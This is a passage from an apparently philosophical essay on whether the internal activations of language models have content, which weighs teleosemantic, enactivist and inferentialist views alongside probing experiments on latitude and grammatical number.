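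*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, is more doubtful. It describes three possibilities: our best theories of representation might apply to current AI systems unchanged, they might apply after important changes, or AI systems might need substantially different theories. It argues that the first is unlikely because models lack direct causal contact with the world and don't undergo natural selection. It is also unclear whether their training is the kind of learning that produces functions. Adapting the theories is plausible, but nobody has settled which changes would work. A wholly new theory might turn out to be an adapted one, or it might be so different that researchers could no longer justify borrowing the methods of cognitive science.

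Even if training produces functions, which functions it produces depends on what it rewards. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most writers fail to notice. A model that continues "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would make a false statement about Poland while correctly predicting the next word. Pre-training rewards the correct prediction, so Williams concludes that a model with no further training has the task of producing probable text.

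A language model's internal states might still have more specific functions that concern the world. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, a model might start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer away from them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively than elsewhere in their argument, that text prediction alone may be enough to give states such functions in formally constrained domains such as board games. Othello is a favourable case because tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves. The moves also determine the board completely, so what the transcripts imply about the board can't differ from its actual state.

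For facts about the wider world, their main argument relies on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Its ratings serve as the reward. If people prefer true answers, internal states that help produce true answers will persist because they carry information about how things are. Williams agrees that this kind of training can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

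But raters reward answers they believe are true. If every rater thought Quito was well north of the equator, training would stabilise an internal state that put Quito too far north. We would want to call that state false, yet it would be doing exactly what training had selected it to do, so it is hard to say which function it failed to perform. The conference abstract raises the more general worry that people's representations of the world, and never the state of the world itself, may explain the selection. In that case, models would represent only a human population's view of things.

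One could answer the worry by asking whether the rewards would have differed if the world had, though the abstract does not discuss this answer. Raters who check answers in an atlas would have rewarded a different answer if surveyors had found Quito somewhere else, so Quito's actual position helps to explain why the internal state persists. Children also learn most geography through their teachers' beliefs, so learning through other people's beliefs can't be enough to rule out content about the world. But this answer makes content depend on how carefully the raters worked, which interpretability researchers seldom know.

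Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to relying on fine-tuning to explain how models refer to things in the world. Suppose a pre-trained model already gives ideal answers, so fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. On that account, the fine-tuned copy would refer to things in the world and the untouched copy would not, although the two are identical. Søgaard considers this absurd, especially since people constantly copy and back up models.

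Teleosemanticists have faced this kind of objection before. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates Swampman, an exact duplicate of a living person. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. A defender of fine-tuning could similarly insist that history matters. Alternatively, they could say that feedback creates no function if it changes nothing, so neither copy refers to anything. The copies would then no longer differ, but the ideal model would, oddly, lack content because it had needed no correction.

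*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu 2026) raises a more general objection. Teleosemantics explains what a state is about once a system uses its states as guides, but Wu argues that it can't explain how a system first comes to use them that way. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from states whose use depends on what they are about. States of the second kind must also be able to fail in a way that the system's own organisation registers, not just in an observer's judgement. Activations are clearly statistical encodings, and Wu leaves open whether they are anything more.

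A teleosemanticist can reply that a model's states need no content when training begins. Even with random weights, what happens in an early layer affects later layers, and training strengthens whichever of these effects lower the loss. This reply describes the use of a state in purely causal terms, but it doesn't explain why the result should count as content. On that point, Wu's objection raises the same problem as Hutto and Myin's.

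### Structure that a model exploits

A structural correspondence is a way of matching internal states with external things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For latitude, it could be as simple as

φ·h(a) > φ·h(b) whenever a lies north of b

where h(a) is the activation vector at the name of city a and φ is a direction in activation space. Williams's biological example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. Several models of route planning propose that the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path while the rat is standing still.

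In a 2024 paper, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a structure like this in the Llama-2 models, which had learned from text alone. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the models' activations at the names of places and historical events. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they used the layer 50 activations at the last token of each name. The probes arranged places and events they hadn't been trained on in a way that closely matched real geography and chronology. The same representations covered both cities and landmarks, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Some individual neurons also tracked position or date.

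This is evidence of a correspondence, but correspondences are very common. Williams argues that one can support content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. Processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and success must depend on how closely those relations match the external ones. If a person's neurons differed in colour, their hues might by chance mirror something in the environment, but this would fail the first requirement because nothing in the brain responds to hue. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's neurons might by chance mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its own activity patterns, but this would fail the second requirement because the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain why the frog catches flies.

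As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites a 2024 experiment by Merullo and colleagues. They isolated the vector that certain layers add when a model moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it during other prompts. The same vector often moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that models may calculate such offsets themselves, which would make their processing sensitive to relations between vectors as well as to individual vectors.

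Chen and colleagues came closer to testing success in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then shifted the activations towards or away from a city's true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance.

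Williams has two reservations. First, Chen and colleagues measured how true the models' answers were. Neither model had received human feedback, so by Williams's own argument the right measure of success was how probable the answers were as text. Second, Chen and colleagues tested only one correspondence. The way people write about places has a structure that resembles geography but doesn't match it exactly. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, Canberra. If a model's activations mirror patterns of word use, and word use partly mirrors the world, then the activations will mirror the world as a side effect.

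To test whether a model exploits real structure or the structure of word use, Williams proposes adjusting the geometry of its activations toward each one separately and comparing how much each adjustment improves performance. For latitude, cities such as Quito would be useful, because Quito is near the equator but articles about its cool mountain weather might place it farther away in the structure of word use. If the geographical adjustment improved performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits geography.

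Experiments on colour have the same limitation. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, then tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. Yetman reports that the correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, and 13% when they scrambled the pairings at random. The model therefore relied on a structure rather than on memorised pairs, but the experiment doesn't show whether that structure was of colours or of the way people use colour words.

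Some researchers think that similarity between models settles whether their internal states have natural content. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models with different designs and different kinds of data increasingly treat the same inputs as similar because they are all approximating one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't explain what any state is about or when it would be in error. Models might simply develop similar useful structures from large datasets. The evidence for the hypothesis has also weakened, because Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that larger models are more likely to look similar by chance, and many of the reported effects disappeared once they controlled for this.

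### Representations or detectors?

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, thinks that even exploited structure isn't enough to make a state work as a representation. The challenge, which comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, is to explain what a state does inside a system that amounts to representing. What gives the state its content is a separate question.

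Facchin begins with receptors, internal states that reliably accompany some external condition. He grants that Dretske's theory can assign them a content, but denies that they work as representations. A gun's firing pin is an example. The pin normally touches the bullet only when someone has pulled the trigger, so

P(trigger pulled | pin touching bullet) > P(trigger pulled)

and gunmakers include the pin because of this relation. But the pin merely passes a cause along, and we learn nothing about guns by saying that it represents the trigger. Facchin then takes what he considers the most demanding account of structural representation and argues that some receptors satisfy all of it. If they do, structural representations are mere causal go-betweens as well.

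The metal strip in a thermostat shows how an internal state could have natural content. The strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its shapes mirrors the order of temperatures. The thermostat works properly only while this structural correspondence holds, and its use of the correspondence explains its success. If a direction in a language model mirrors latitude and helps the model give correct answers, it seems to have the same claim to natural content as the strip.

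A conservative could accept that the strip represents temperature. The conservative standard as stated allows this, since the strip has the function of indicating temperature and can fail to do so. But then the claim that a model represents latitude is much less interesting than it sounds. Alternatively, the conservative could also require that the system use the state when the thing it stands for is absent, as the rat may do when it plans a route. Some interpretability results suggest that language models do this. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments from 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for a rhyming word became active before the model began the line that would end with it. The word had not yet been written, so a detector would have had nothing to respond to. A critic could still say that the feature is only an early cause of the word, as a wound spring is an early cause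 of a clock's chime.

### Number and latitude compared

Grammatical number has the better claim to natural content of the two running examples. The experiment by Lasri and colleagues supports the claims that the model's internal states carry information about number and that the model uses this information. Training is also a plausible source of correctness conditions, because predicting the next word depends directly on number, without requiring raters or facts beyond the text. English speakers created grammatical number, but that alone doesn't make the pattern's content conventional. A dog, for example, can learn that a doorbell signals visitors without taking part in the conventions of doorbells.

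The claim still depends on what happened in training. In most sentences, the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, so a pattern that tracked the nearest noun's number would usually match the subject's too. If sentences like "The key to the cabinets is" helped shape the weights, we have a reason to say that the pattern's function is to carry the subject's number. The pattern would then be false when it takes its "plural" form after "The key to the cabinets". If those sentences were too rare to affect the weights, its function might be to carry the nearest noun's number, and the "plural" form would be correct there.

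The case of latitude is much less settled. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are evidence that internal states carry information about latitude, and those of Chen and colleagues are some evidence that models use such information, though the two studies examined different models. Pre-training would favour tracking latitude only if doing so improved the prediction of text. Fine-tuning would favour it only if raters with reliable knowledge judged answers that depended on location. Geography and the structure of word use also remain rival explanations of the correspondence between internal states and latitude. The theories therefore don't yet determine whether a pattern that places Quito too far north misrepresents its latitude or correctly represents something else.

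A model's internal state may be about something we have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model's training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours that its contents may not match human concepts. A pattern might combine position, climate and the way travel writers describe mountains, because the combination helps with prediction. The pattern would then have natural content, but a researcher who labelled it "latitude" would misdescribe that content.

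### What a radical would still find missing

None of the philosophers discussed here considers in detail how the radical position applies to language models, but Hutto and Myin's arguments about animals suggest what a radical would say. A radical could accept every experimental result, and even accept that training gives some activation patterns a function. A pattern that appears with the wrong subject would then have failed to do what training shaped it to do. But the radical would deny, as with the frog's snap at a pellet, that calling the failure a falsehood explains anything further.

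Fine-tuning gives the radical an argument against natural content in language models that doesn't apply to frogs. Human raters prefer true answers to false ones, so fine-tuning is the conservative's best case that models are subject to norms of truth rather than norms of successful prediction. But raters can prefer true answers only because they already make claims, check them and correct one another. The radical can therefore argue that these norms depend on language and social practice, which natural content is not supposed to require.

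A conservative can answer that the raters are only part of the causal history. Dog breeders select for behaviour that suits their own purposes, and the dogs still end up with dispositions of their own. This answer works well for functions in general, since a breeder's choices can give a behaviour a function, but it is less convincing for truth. If we left the raters' shared standards out of the account of fine-tuning, we could still say that the model gives answers people reward, but we would lose the reason for saying that its internal states are supposed to be true.

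## Can language models get content from human social and linguistic practice instead?

Radical enactivists argue that content arises when people make claims in a shared language and hold one another to standards of truth. A language model learns from an enormous number of such claims. Even if none of its internal states has natural content, it might get content from the people who wrote its training text, the people who talk to it, or the researchers who study it.

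Neither Hutto nor Myin appears to have published a response to language models, so we have to infer what their view implies for models from what they say about people.

### How practices could create norms of truth

Hutto and Myin think truth needs a kind of norm that biological function can't supply. They find it in language users who, as the philosopher Huw Price puts it, "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves".

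Suppose a traveller tells a friend that Quito must be far from the equator because it is so cool there. The friend shows him in an atlas that Quito is close to the equator, and he withdraws the claim. By making the claim, he had accepted that Quito's location would decide whether he was right, and his friend could hold him to that. Even if both had accepted the wrong answer, the claim would still have been false, and anyone with an atlas could have shown that later.

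This account seems to go in a circle. Satne, in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, sets out the problem, which she and Hutto call the essential tension:

1. Thought with content develops through taking part in sociocultural practices.
2. Taking part in those practices requires intelligence.
3. Intelligence requires intentionality.
4. Intentionality requires content.

If all four statements are true, nobody could join the practices without already having the content that the practices are supposed to produce. Hutto, Myin and Satne reject the fourth. They hold that a child can watch, follow and copy others while its mind is directed at people and objects but does not yet have content.

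Satne suggests that such a child would need a tendency to conform, an ability to coordinate with the group, and a sensitivity to other people's approval and disapproval. She thinks children can perceive approval directly, without working out what anyone believes, and she cites evidence of social interaction in babies as young as two months. Her account is meant to improve on that of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which early humans could cooperate because each knew the other's goal and knew that the other knew theirs. Satne objects that thoughts about other people's thoughts already seem to have the content that Tomasello wants to explain.

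Wittgenstein's imaginary community of builders shows how a child might begin to get content from social practice. The child learns to bring a slab when the bricklayer calls "slab!" and a block when he calls "block!". Wallis argues in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) that the child need not know that either word refers to anything. Training connects each sound with something the child can already do, just as it connects "fetch" with something a dog can do. By mistakenly treating the child as someone who thinks about slabs, the bricklayer gradually teaches the child to think about them.

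Conformity alone would give a child a sense of what people do, but not a norm of truth. If everyone in a community thinks Quito is far from the equator, a child who conforms perfectly will say so too. Satne makes a similar point against Tomasello, arguing that seeing things from the group's point of view falls short of seeing them objectively, but her own proposal has the same gap. The practice must also include ways of checking claims against something other than agreement, such as surveying, and people who accept the results even when they contradict what they think. The main thing left to explain is how a group without content could come to do this.

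Hutto and Myin only outline their explanation, which they describe as "multi-storey", with practices adding something new on top of basic cognition without changing its fundamental character. *Keeping cognition kinky*, a reply to a critic of radical enactivism, adds that the new storey needs a special kind of explanation because it does more than elaborate what was there before.

### Korbak and the signalling game

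Korbak (2019), in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, argues that content can arise without social or linguistic practices. He is responding to an argument about the brain, which Andy Clark thinks predicts its sensory input. To do this, the brain seems to need hypotheses about the world, which have content, but it receives only sensory signals, which have none on the radical view. Clark thinks the brain can pull itself up by its own bootstraps, which he calls "bootstrap heaven". Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, replies that the brain's actual situation makes this "bootstrap hell".

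Korbak's first objection is that unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data, can produce representations with content. His second is that the radicals' own account of how content began relies on equivalent bootstrapping, since it also has to explain how content arose where there was none. He illustrates his case with neural language models and the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on signalling games.

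Language models are an awkward example for the first objection because they don't show that content can arise without social practice. Nobody labels the subjects of sentences as singular or plural during pre-training, yet the model's activations come to carry that information. This may show that nobody has to teach a model content explicitly. But people who were already making claims wrote the training text, so a radical could accept that the trained model has content and attribute that content to the writers.

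Signalling games are a fairer test because the players begin without a language. In the simplest version, the world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. Both players get a reward if the act's number matches the state's. At first they choose at random, so they succeed half of the time.

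In one simple learning method, the sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball to decide what to do, then puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the kind they drew.

Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A has two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The chances of success in the next round are

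- in state 1: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18
- in state 2: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12
- overall: (1/2 × 11/18) + (1/2 × 5/12) = 37/72, or about 51.4%.

One lucky round has raised the chance of success by a little over one percentage point. Each success makes the choices behind it more likely, and in this version of the game the players eventually settle on using A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. Both arrangements work equally well, so the signals are conventional, even though the players never agreed on a convention.

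Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states:

I(A) = Σ P(s|A) log₂ [P(s|A) / P(s)]

where the sum runs over the states s. In the first arrangement, signal A raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 1 and rules out state 2. The calculation is then 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5), which is one bit, and signal B carries one bit about state 2 in the same way. The signals started with no information and now carry all there is to carry.

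Suppose that the sender slips one time in ten in both states. The signals become less informative, but the measure gives us no reason to call the tenth case an error, as with the activation pattern that matched the subject 90% of the time. The rewards could provide a reason, because both players learned to use A through its success in state 1. This is a small-scale version of the teleosemantic answer, with rewards in place of natural selection.

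Judging from what Hutto and Myin say about function, the radical reply is that successful coordination isn't truth. When the sender makes a mistake, the players miss a reward, but we can describe that without saying that anyone said anything false. Signal A could mean "the state is 1" or "do act 1", and both readings fit every round of the game. On the second reading, the signal is a command, which can be bad but not false. Wallis interprets the alarm calls of vervet monkeys similarly. The monkeys have different calls for snakes and big cats, and he suggests that a call triggers the right behaviour, such as climbing a tree, without representing a cat.

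Korbak's second objection is harder to answer. Satne's proposal relies on conformity, coordination and approval, which look a lot like the game's matching and rewards. If these can't produce truth between two players, it's unclear why they would in a village. A radical could answer that villagers can also challenge claims, ask for reasons and withdraw what they said. But we could add these moves to the game and let its players inspect the state of the world for themselves. If the richer game eventually produced claims that were true or false, Korbak would be right that content can be bootstrapped from simpler beginnings. The radical could agree and say that the richer game had become a sociocultural practice. They would then disagree only about how much of a practice content requires, with the radical holding that the two-state game doesn't have enough.

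### Does the hard problem apply to language too?

In a 2015 review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Harvey objected that Hutto and Myin reject representation in basic cognition but keep an old-fashioned representational view of language, in which sentences are public objects that express propositions. Harvey thinks this leaves them with a hard problem of their own, because they must explain how a sentence, which is a pattern of sound or ink, gets a correctness condition.

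Harvey thinks most of Hutto and Myin's account of how children learn language would survive without the view that sentences contain propositions. In their account, children's abilities grow with the support of other people and gradually become less tied to the immediate situation. But people who can read experience words as having definite meanings, and an account of language without representation has to explain why. Harvey suggests looking at how learning a language makes patterns of attention more stable and more similar across people.

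Hutto and Myin justify their appeal to the social sciences with what they call relaxed naturalism, in which philosophy and science constrain each other but neither has to reduce to the other. This lets them mention norms without first translating them into physics or biology. But to answer Harvey, they must also explain how a norm of correcting people gives rise to a condition under which a sentence is true.

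If Harvey is right, radicals must either solve this problem or also deny that language has content. If language has no content, models have none to inherit, but they also no longer differ from people in this respect, because "Quito is far from the equator" would have no content when a person said it either. The rest of this section assumes that Hutto and Myin can still hold that public language has content.

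### Inheriting content from text

We can refer to Aristotle without knowing much about him, because we got his name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Saul Kripke made this account of names famous. A language model also got the word "Aristotle" from people in this chain, so perhaps its outputs are about Aristotle for the same reason.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend a view of this kind. As externalists, they hold that content depends partly on a system's surroundings and history. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With different training data, the same network might have learned to predict political affiliation. They start from the idea that the network's output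 of 550 means what it does because of its training history.

They compare content with the value of a banknote. Searching a dollar bill's atoms and threads would never reveal its value, because the value comes from how people use the bill. They argue that content in AI systems is likewise a matter of "environmental and sociological detail", and that much interpretability research looks for it in the wrong place. They allow internal states some part in fixing content. They also warn that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings. In Kripke's chains, for example, speakers intend to use a name as others used it, and a model may have no such intentions.

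Their externalism is broader than the sociocultural standard because it includes evolutionary history among the things that can fix content, which a conservative would welcome but a radical would not. But its social part fits the radical view of language well. Suppose a model outputs "Quito is north of Bogotá". The words belong to English, the model produces them because of how English speakers use them, and Quito is in fact south of Bogotá. The sentence therefore seems just as false as it would be in a guidebook.

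Many enactivists could accept this much. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs deny that the fluency of models shows that they have mental capacities, or even that they model ours. They explain the fluency differently: they think much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, and that models can capture these patterns. Their denial is about minds, so it is compatible with the view that a model's sentences inherit meaning from the people whose patterns they follow.

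Inheritance explains the content of a model's internal states less easily than the content of its outputs. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank answers that no single point in the network means anything in particular. Cappelen and Dever present Lucie as sceptical, but their explanation of the score doesn't straightforwardly extend to the neuron. The bank uses the score of 550 to decide who gets a loan, and the assessors used similar numbers before it, but nobody has ever used the neuron's 13,483 to communicate anything.

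A radical has no obvious reason to extend inherited content from a model's output to the activations that produced it. Compressed files might seem to provide one, because we would happily say that the bits in a compressed encyclopedia contain the article on Quito, even though they look nothing like sentences. But people designed the compression so that they could get the sentences back, and they read the result. An activation pattern has no such users. Later layers of the model use it, but those layers don't make claims or hold anyone to claims.

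Wallis would reject the search for inner representations altogether. He thinks models capture "cultural intelligence" by predicting the next step in a practice, without building representations of things. He illustrates thinking in practices with an interview from early Soviet psychology. An experimenter asked an illiterate peasant which of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log belonged together, and the peasant wanted to include the log because the tools were useless without wood. On Wallis's reading, the hammer made the peasant think of building, not of a category of tools. *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding* (2021) had already applied ideas from radical enactivism to language, so Wallis comes closer than most to a radical account of models.

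He says that models have no problem connecting symbols with the world, because practices consist of activities and activities are internal to the system. But he also says that activities need an embodied agent, and he traces some of the models' mistakes, such as recommending glue on pizza, to their never having tasted glue. The child's token for carrying a slab is connected with carrying slabs, whereas a model's token is connected with the word "slab", and the model did none of the carrying. Without the inheritance route, his account leaves it unclear how the model's tokens could be about building.

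If content comes from social practices of making and checking claims, a model's outputs have content about latitude more clearly than about grammatical number, even though the case for natural content was stronger for number. "Quito is north of Bogotá" makes a claim about latitude, and people have public ways of checking it. "The key to the cabinets are" breaks a norm of grammar, but it isn't a false statement and doesn't make a claim about grammatical number. In both cases, these practices don't give content to the activation patterns behind the outputs.

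### Taking part in the practice

A model might produce false sentences without claiming anything. People are held responsible for what they say. The traveller has to defend his claim about Quito or take it back, and his friends will trust him less if he keeps making such mistakes. A model might count as making claims of its own if other speakers could hold it responsible for its words in this way.

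Robert Brandom's inferentialism gives the most developed account of what this would involve. On his view, asserting something means committing oneself to it and to whatever follows from it, and owing reasons to anyone who asks. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and of whether they are entitled to them. Carl Sachs, commenting on Hutto and Myin's summary of their book *Evolving Enactivism*, suggests that this account suits enactivism better than the one they seem to take from Jerry Fodor.

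Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory also suits language models, because it explains meaning through norms and inferences among language users rather than starting from a link between words and the world. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies the norms, and propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus. They acknowledge a tension between Brandom's theory, which is about statements and reasons, and a transformer's processing, which operates below the level of statements and reasons.

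The formula they give for training the reward model shows how human judgement enters. For a single comparison it is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the response that people preferred, y₂ is the other response, r is the rating that the reward model gives, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If both responses get the same rating, L is about 0.69. If the preferred response gets a rating two points higher, L falls to about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the ratings apart in the direction people chose. Quito's actual position can affect L only by affecting people's choices.

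On a consensus theory of truth, that may be all we need. It isn't enough for Hutto and Myin, because a standard "beyond themselves" must allow that everyone could be wrong. Rating a response also isn't the same as challenging a claim, since the raters don't ask the model for its reasons or let it defend its answer. Rating is more like the early training of the bricklayer's apprentice, before the child says anything that could be true.

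Ordinary conversation looks more promising, since a user can object to an answer and the model can defend it or take it back. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this still isn't participation, because only the people in the exchange enforce standards of correctness and bear responsibility, and an output has whatever standing they give it. A model that apologises doesn't thereby become open to sanction by others or suffer consequences if it loses their trust. Fenoglio also draws on Brandom, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Arai and Tsugawa.

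Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show otherwise, because what matters is a position in a practice, not an ability. This applies even to experiments on a model's activations. Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations, tested whether the model reported them, and found a limited and unreliable form of introspection. For Fenoglio, such results concern causes, and a causal link between an internal state and a report doesn't make the report a commitment. But if no ability matters, then something about our institutions must keep models out, and institutions can change. Fenoglio leaves open whether future arrangements could give artificial systems the position they now lack.

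Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann think the obstacle lies in the models themselves. Downes, who calls their article "really wrong" but interestingly so, reports in *Large Language Models (LLMs)* that they propose a view of cognition based on embodiment, participation and precariousness. A precarious being has to keep acting to continue existing, so what happens matters to it. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models in their present form can't be linguistic agents in the way that people are. One of their examples is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people invent to discuss sensitive subjects on platforms that would otherwise remove their posts. Those people have something to lose if others misunderstand them or the platform catches them.

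It doesn't follow that a model's outputs have no content. An encyclopedia has no body and nothing to lose, but its sentences can be false. The argument bears on whether the model itself makes the claims in its outputs. A speaker may not need a body of its own, since a company can make a claim in its annual report and be penalized if the claim is false. But a company consists of people who have bodies and can lose their jobs.

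If a future model met all of these conditions, it would make claims, but we still couldn't conclude that its activation patterns did. Radicals treat people the same way. They say that the traveller made a false claim about Quito, but they describe what happened in his brain without mentioning truth. Philosophers call such inner processes subpersonal because they belong to parts of a person.

Sachs doubts that the two kinds of cognition can be separated so sharply. He compares the radical view to chessboxing, a sport in which players alternate between chess and boxing, and points out that judging what we see feels like a single activity. The same doubt arises for a language model if one pattern of activations regularly determines whether it claims that Quito is north of Bogotá or the reverse. We would want to know why the pattern carries none of the claim's content. The radical can reply that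 a speaker's vocal cords also affect what she says, but they affect every word, whereas the pattern would specifically affect claims about latitude. The radical needs to explain that difference, and Hutto and Myin's outline of how content began doesn't explain it.

### Assigning content from outside

People can also assign content to things. Someone who paints a scale beside a column of mercury has made an instrument whose readings can be wrong. If the scale slips down by a centimetre, the thermometer shows the wrong temperature, although the mercury behaves as it did before.

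Researchers could do the same with an activation pattern. They could fit a probe to a model, agree that its output counts as a reading of latitude in degrees, and publish a procedure for checking it against an atlas. The reading for Quito could then be false. Of the three routes, only this one clearly gives content to internal states, and a radical could accept it because it relies only on human practice.

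Human practice can give language models content, but it does so rather too easily. Foresters could agree to treat the number of rings in a tree as a statement of its age, and if a tree failed to add a ring in a bad year, its ring count would then be a false statement. The convention would be workable, but adopting it would teach us nothing new about trees. Wallis describes a device that illustrates the same point, with a light sensor aimed at the evening sky and a lamp that switches on when the first star appears. To someone who knows astronomy, the lamp means that Venus is there, but Wallis says that for the device itself it means at most that light is falling on the sensor.

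Daniel Dennett's approach to content is more restrictive. Satne describes him as explaining content through the practice of ascribing it. We treat a chess program as wanting to protect its queen because this lets us predict its moves, and the ascription is justified only if it predicts them successfully. That would rule out many arbitrary labels. But in Dennett's central cases we ascribe beliefs and desires to a whole system based on what it does, so his approach supports "the model takes Quito to be north of Bogotá" more directly than a claim about one direction in one layer. Frances Egan's view, on which content is a gloss that helps researchers explain a mechanism, is closer to what interpretability researchers do with single features.

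Social norms also govern what researchers say to one another. When a researcher claims that a direction represents latitude, others can ask for evidence, repeat the experiment and make her withdraw the claim. These norms give her sentence content and make it true or false, but they don't give the direction content. If her colleagues find that the direction tracks temperature instead, she was wrong about the model, but that doesn't make the model's activations for Quito wrong. They would have been wrong only if someone had first adopted the direction as an instrument for measuring latitude, and then the mistake would have been in the reading that people took from it.

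## What would a probe have to show under each standard?

When researchers say that an activation pattern represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, their first evidence usually comes from a probe. High probe accuracy supports only the weakest claim, that this information can be decoded from the activations. Researchers have therefore added controls and interventions. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* combines these into a test for misrepresentation. The results establish different things depending on where a representation's content comes from.

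### Training a probe

To probe for the number of the subject, a researcher

1. runs the model on several thousand phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the activation vector h at the last word of each,
2. labels each phrase "singular" or "plural" according to its subject,
3. fits a classifier to most of the labelled vectors, and
4. tests the classifier on phrases she held back.

The simplest classifier is linear. With two labels, it computes

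P(plural) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses the vector w and the number b so that plural phrases get high values and singular phrases low ones. The language model's own weights don't change.

A probe that fails on the vector at one word may succeed on the vector at another. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, the encoding of the subject's grammatical number starts at the subject and reaches the position of the verb by the last layer.

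Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher tests her probe on 1,000 new phrases, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and that it gets 95% of each half right. The number of the subject is worth one bit, and the information in the probe's answers is

I = 1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

The activations contain at least as much information about the new phrases as the probe recovers, because the probe has no other source for it. They may contain more that a better probe could extract.

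### What the probe learned by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so it may have learned the task on its own. If the activations identify the words in a phrase, a flexible enough probe could memorise which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word form in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always count as an adverb, for instance. The language model can't have learned labels that the researchers made up, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is

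selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but given its high control score, it could have memorised almost all the answers.

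The more flexible probe also tended to misclassify "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the category "plural proper noun" came from the probe, which built it from information in the model.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline check, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it to interpret its part-of-speech results. But the measure has known problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word a single label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task is therefore best solved by pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022)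 describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments had suggested the opposite.

For grammatical number, the researcher could give each subject noun a random label, so that "key" might count as plural and "keys" as singular. Suppose her probe scores 58% on this task (another invented figure). Its selectivity is 37 points, which is high given that guessing would score 50%. She can largely rule out that the probe memorised the nouns, but not that the activations track some other property that usually accompanies the subject's number, because a probe for that property could be just as selective.

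### Networks that have learned nothing

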